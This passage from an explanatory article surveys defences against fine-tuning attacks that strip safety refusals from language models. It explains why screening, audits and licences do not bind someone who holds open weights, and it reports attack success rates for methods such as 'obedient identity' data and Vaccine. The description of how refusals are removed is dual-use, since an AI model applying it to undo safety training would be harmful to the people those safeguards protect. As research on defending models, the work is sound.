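| Use | Original model writes the first 15 tokens | Provider | Similar to a forced refusal: 49% to 14% on Gemma-2, 69% to 17% on Mistral | A second model, loss of the customer's opening |

A provider can combine several of these defences. Screening and added refusals act on the data, the constraint applies during training, and an audit checks the resulting model, so an attack that gets past one defence may still fail at another. But few of the experiments tested combinations, and none of the rates was measured on a complete service that uses all of these defences.

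#### Why the defences do not bind someone who holds the weights

Nearly all of these defences assume that the attacker can only upload a file of training examples and receive answers. Someone who has downloaded an open model trains it themselves, so nobody screens the examples or adds refusals to them, and they can use the ordinary loss. They also run the finished model on their own hardware, where nobody audits it, adds a prompt or replaces the opening. Eiras and colleagues state that it is impossible to stop malicious users from fine-tuning a released model on harmful data.

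Such a person also has little reason to use an obedient identity, whose advantage is that the training examples look harmless to an inspector. Without an inspector, the person can train on openly harmful examples, which were more effective on most of the models researchers have tested.

Safety training before release is the only defence that comes with the weights, and users can train further on top of it. Teaching Llama-2 to recover from a harmful opening gave only partial protection against the AOA data. Vaccine, which disturbs the model's hidden states during safety training and is meant to make that training more stable, did worse in a test on openly harmful data. Goel and colleagues measured attack success rates of 86% to 89% with Vaccine and about 97% without it.

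Open-weight developers can also set conditions in a licence. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a licence could require users to pass a set of safety tests before releasing a fine-tuned version, to mix safety data into their training data, or to train with a penalty for moving away from the original model. An honest company might well comply, since these measures also protect it from accidentally making its model less safe. To stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, the developer would have to find out about the model and then enforce the licence.

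It was also unclear who would be liable for the harm. If one company trains a model to refuse and another removes the refusals, the fine-tuning may break the causal link between the first company and the harm. Qi and colleagues doubted that the law at the time would hold anyone responsible. They therefore advised customers not to rely on the original model's safety. A company that fine-tunes a tutor for schoolchildren, for example, should invest in safety as seriously as the original developer did.
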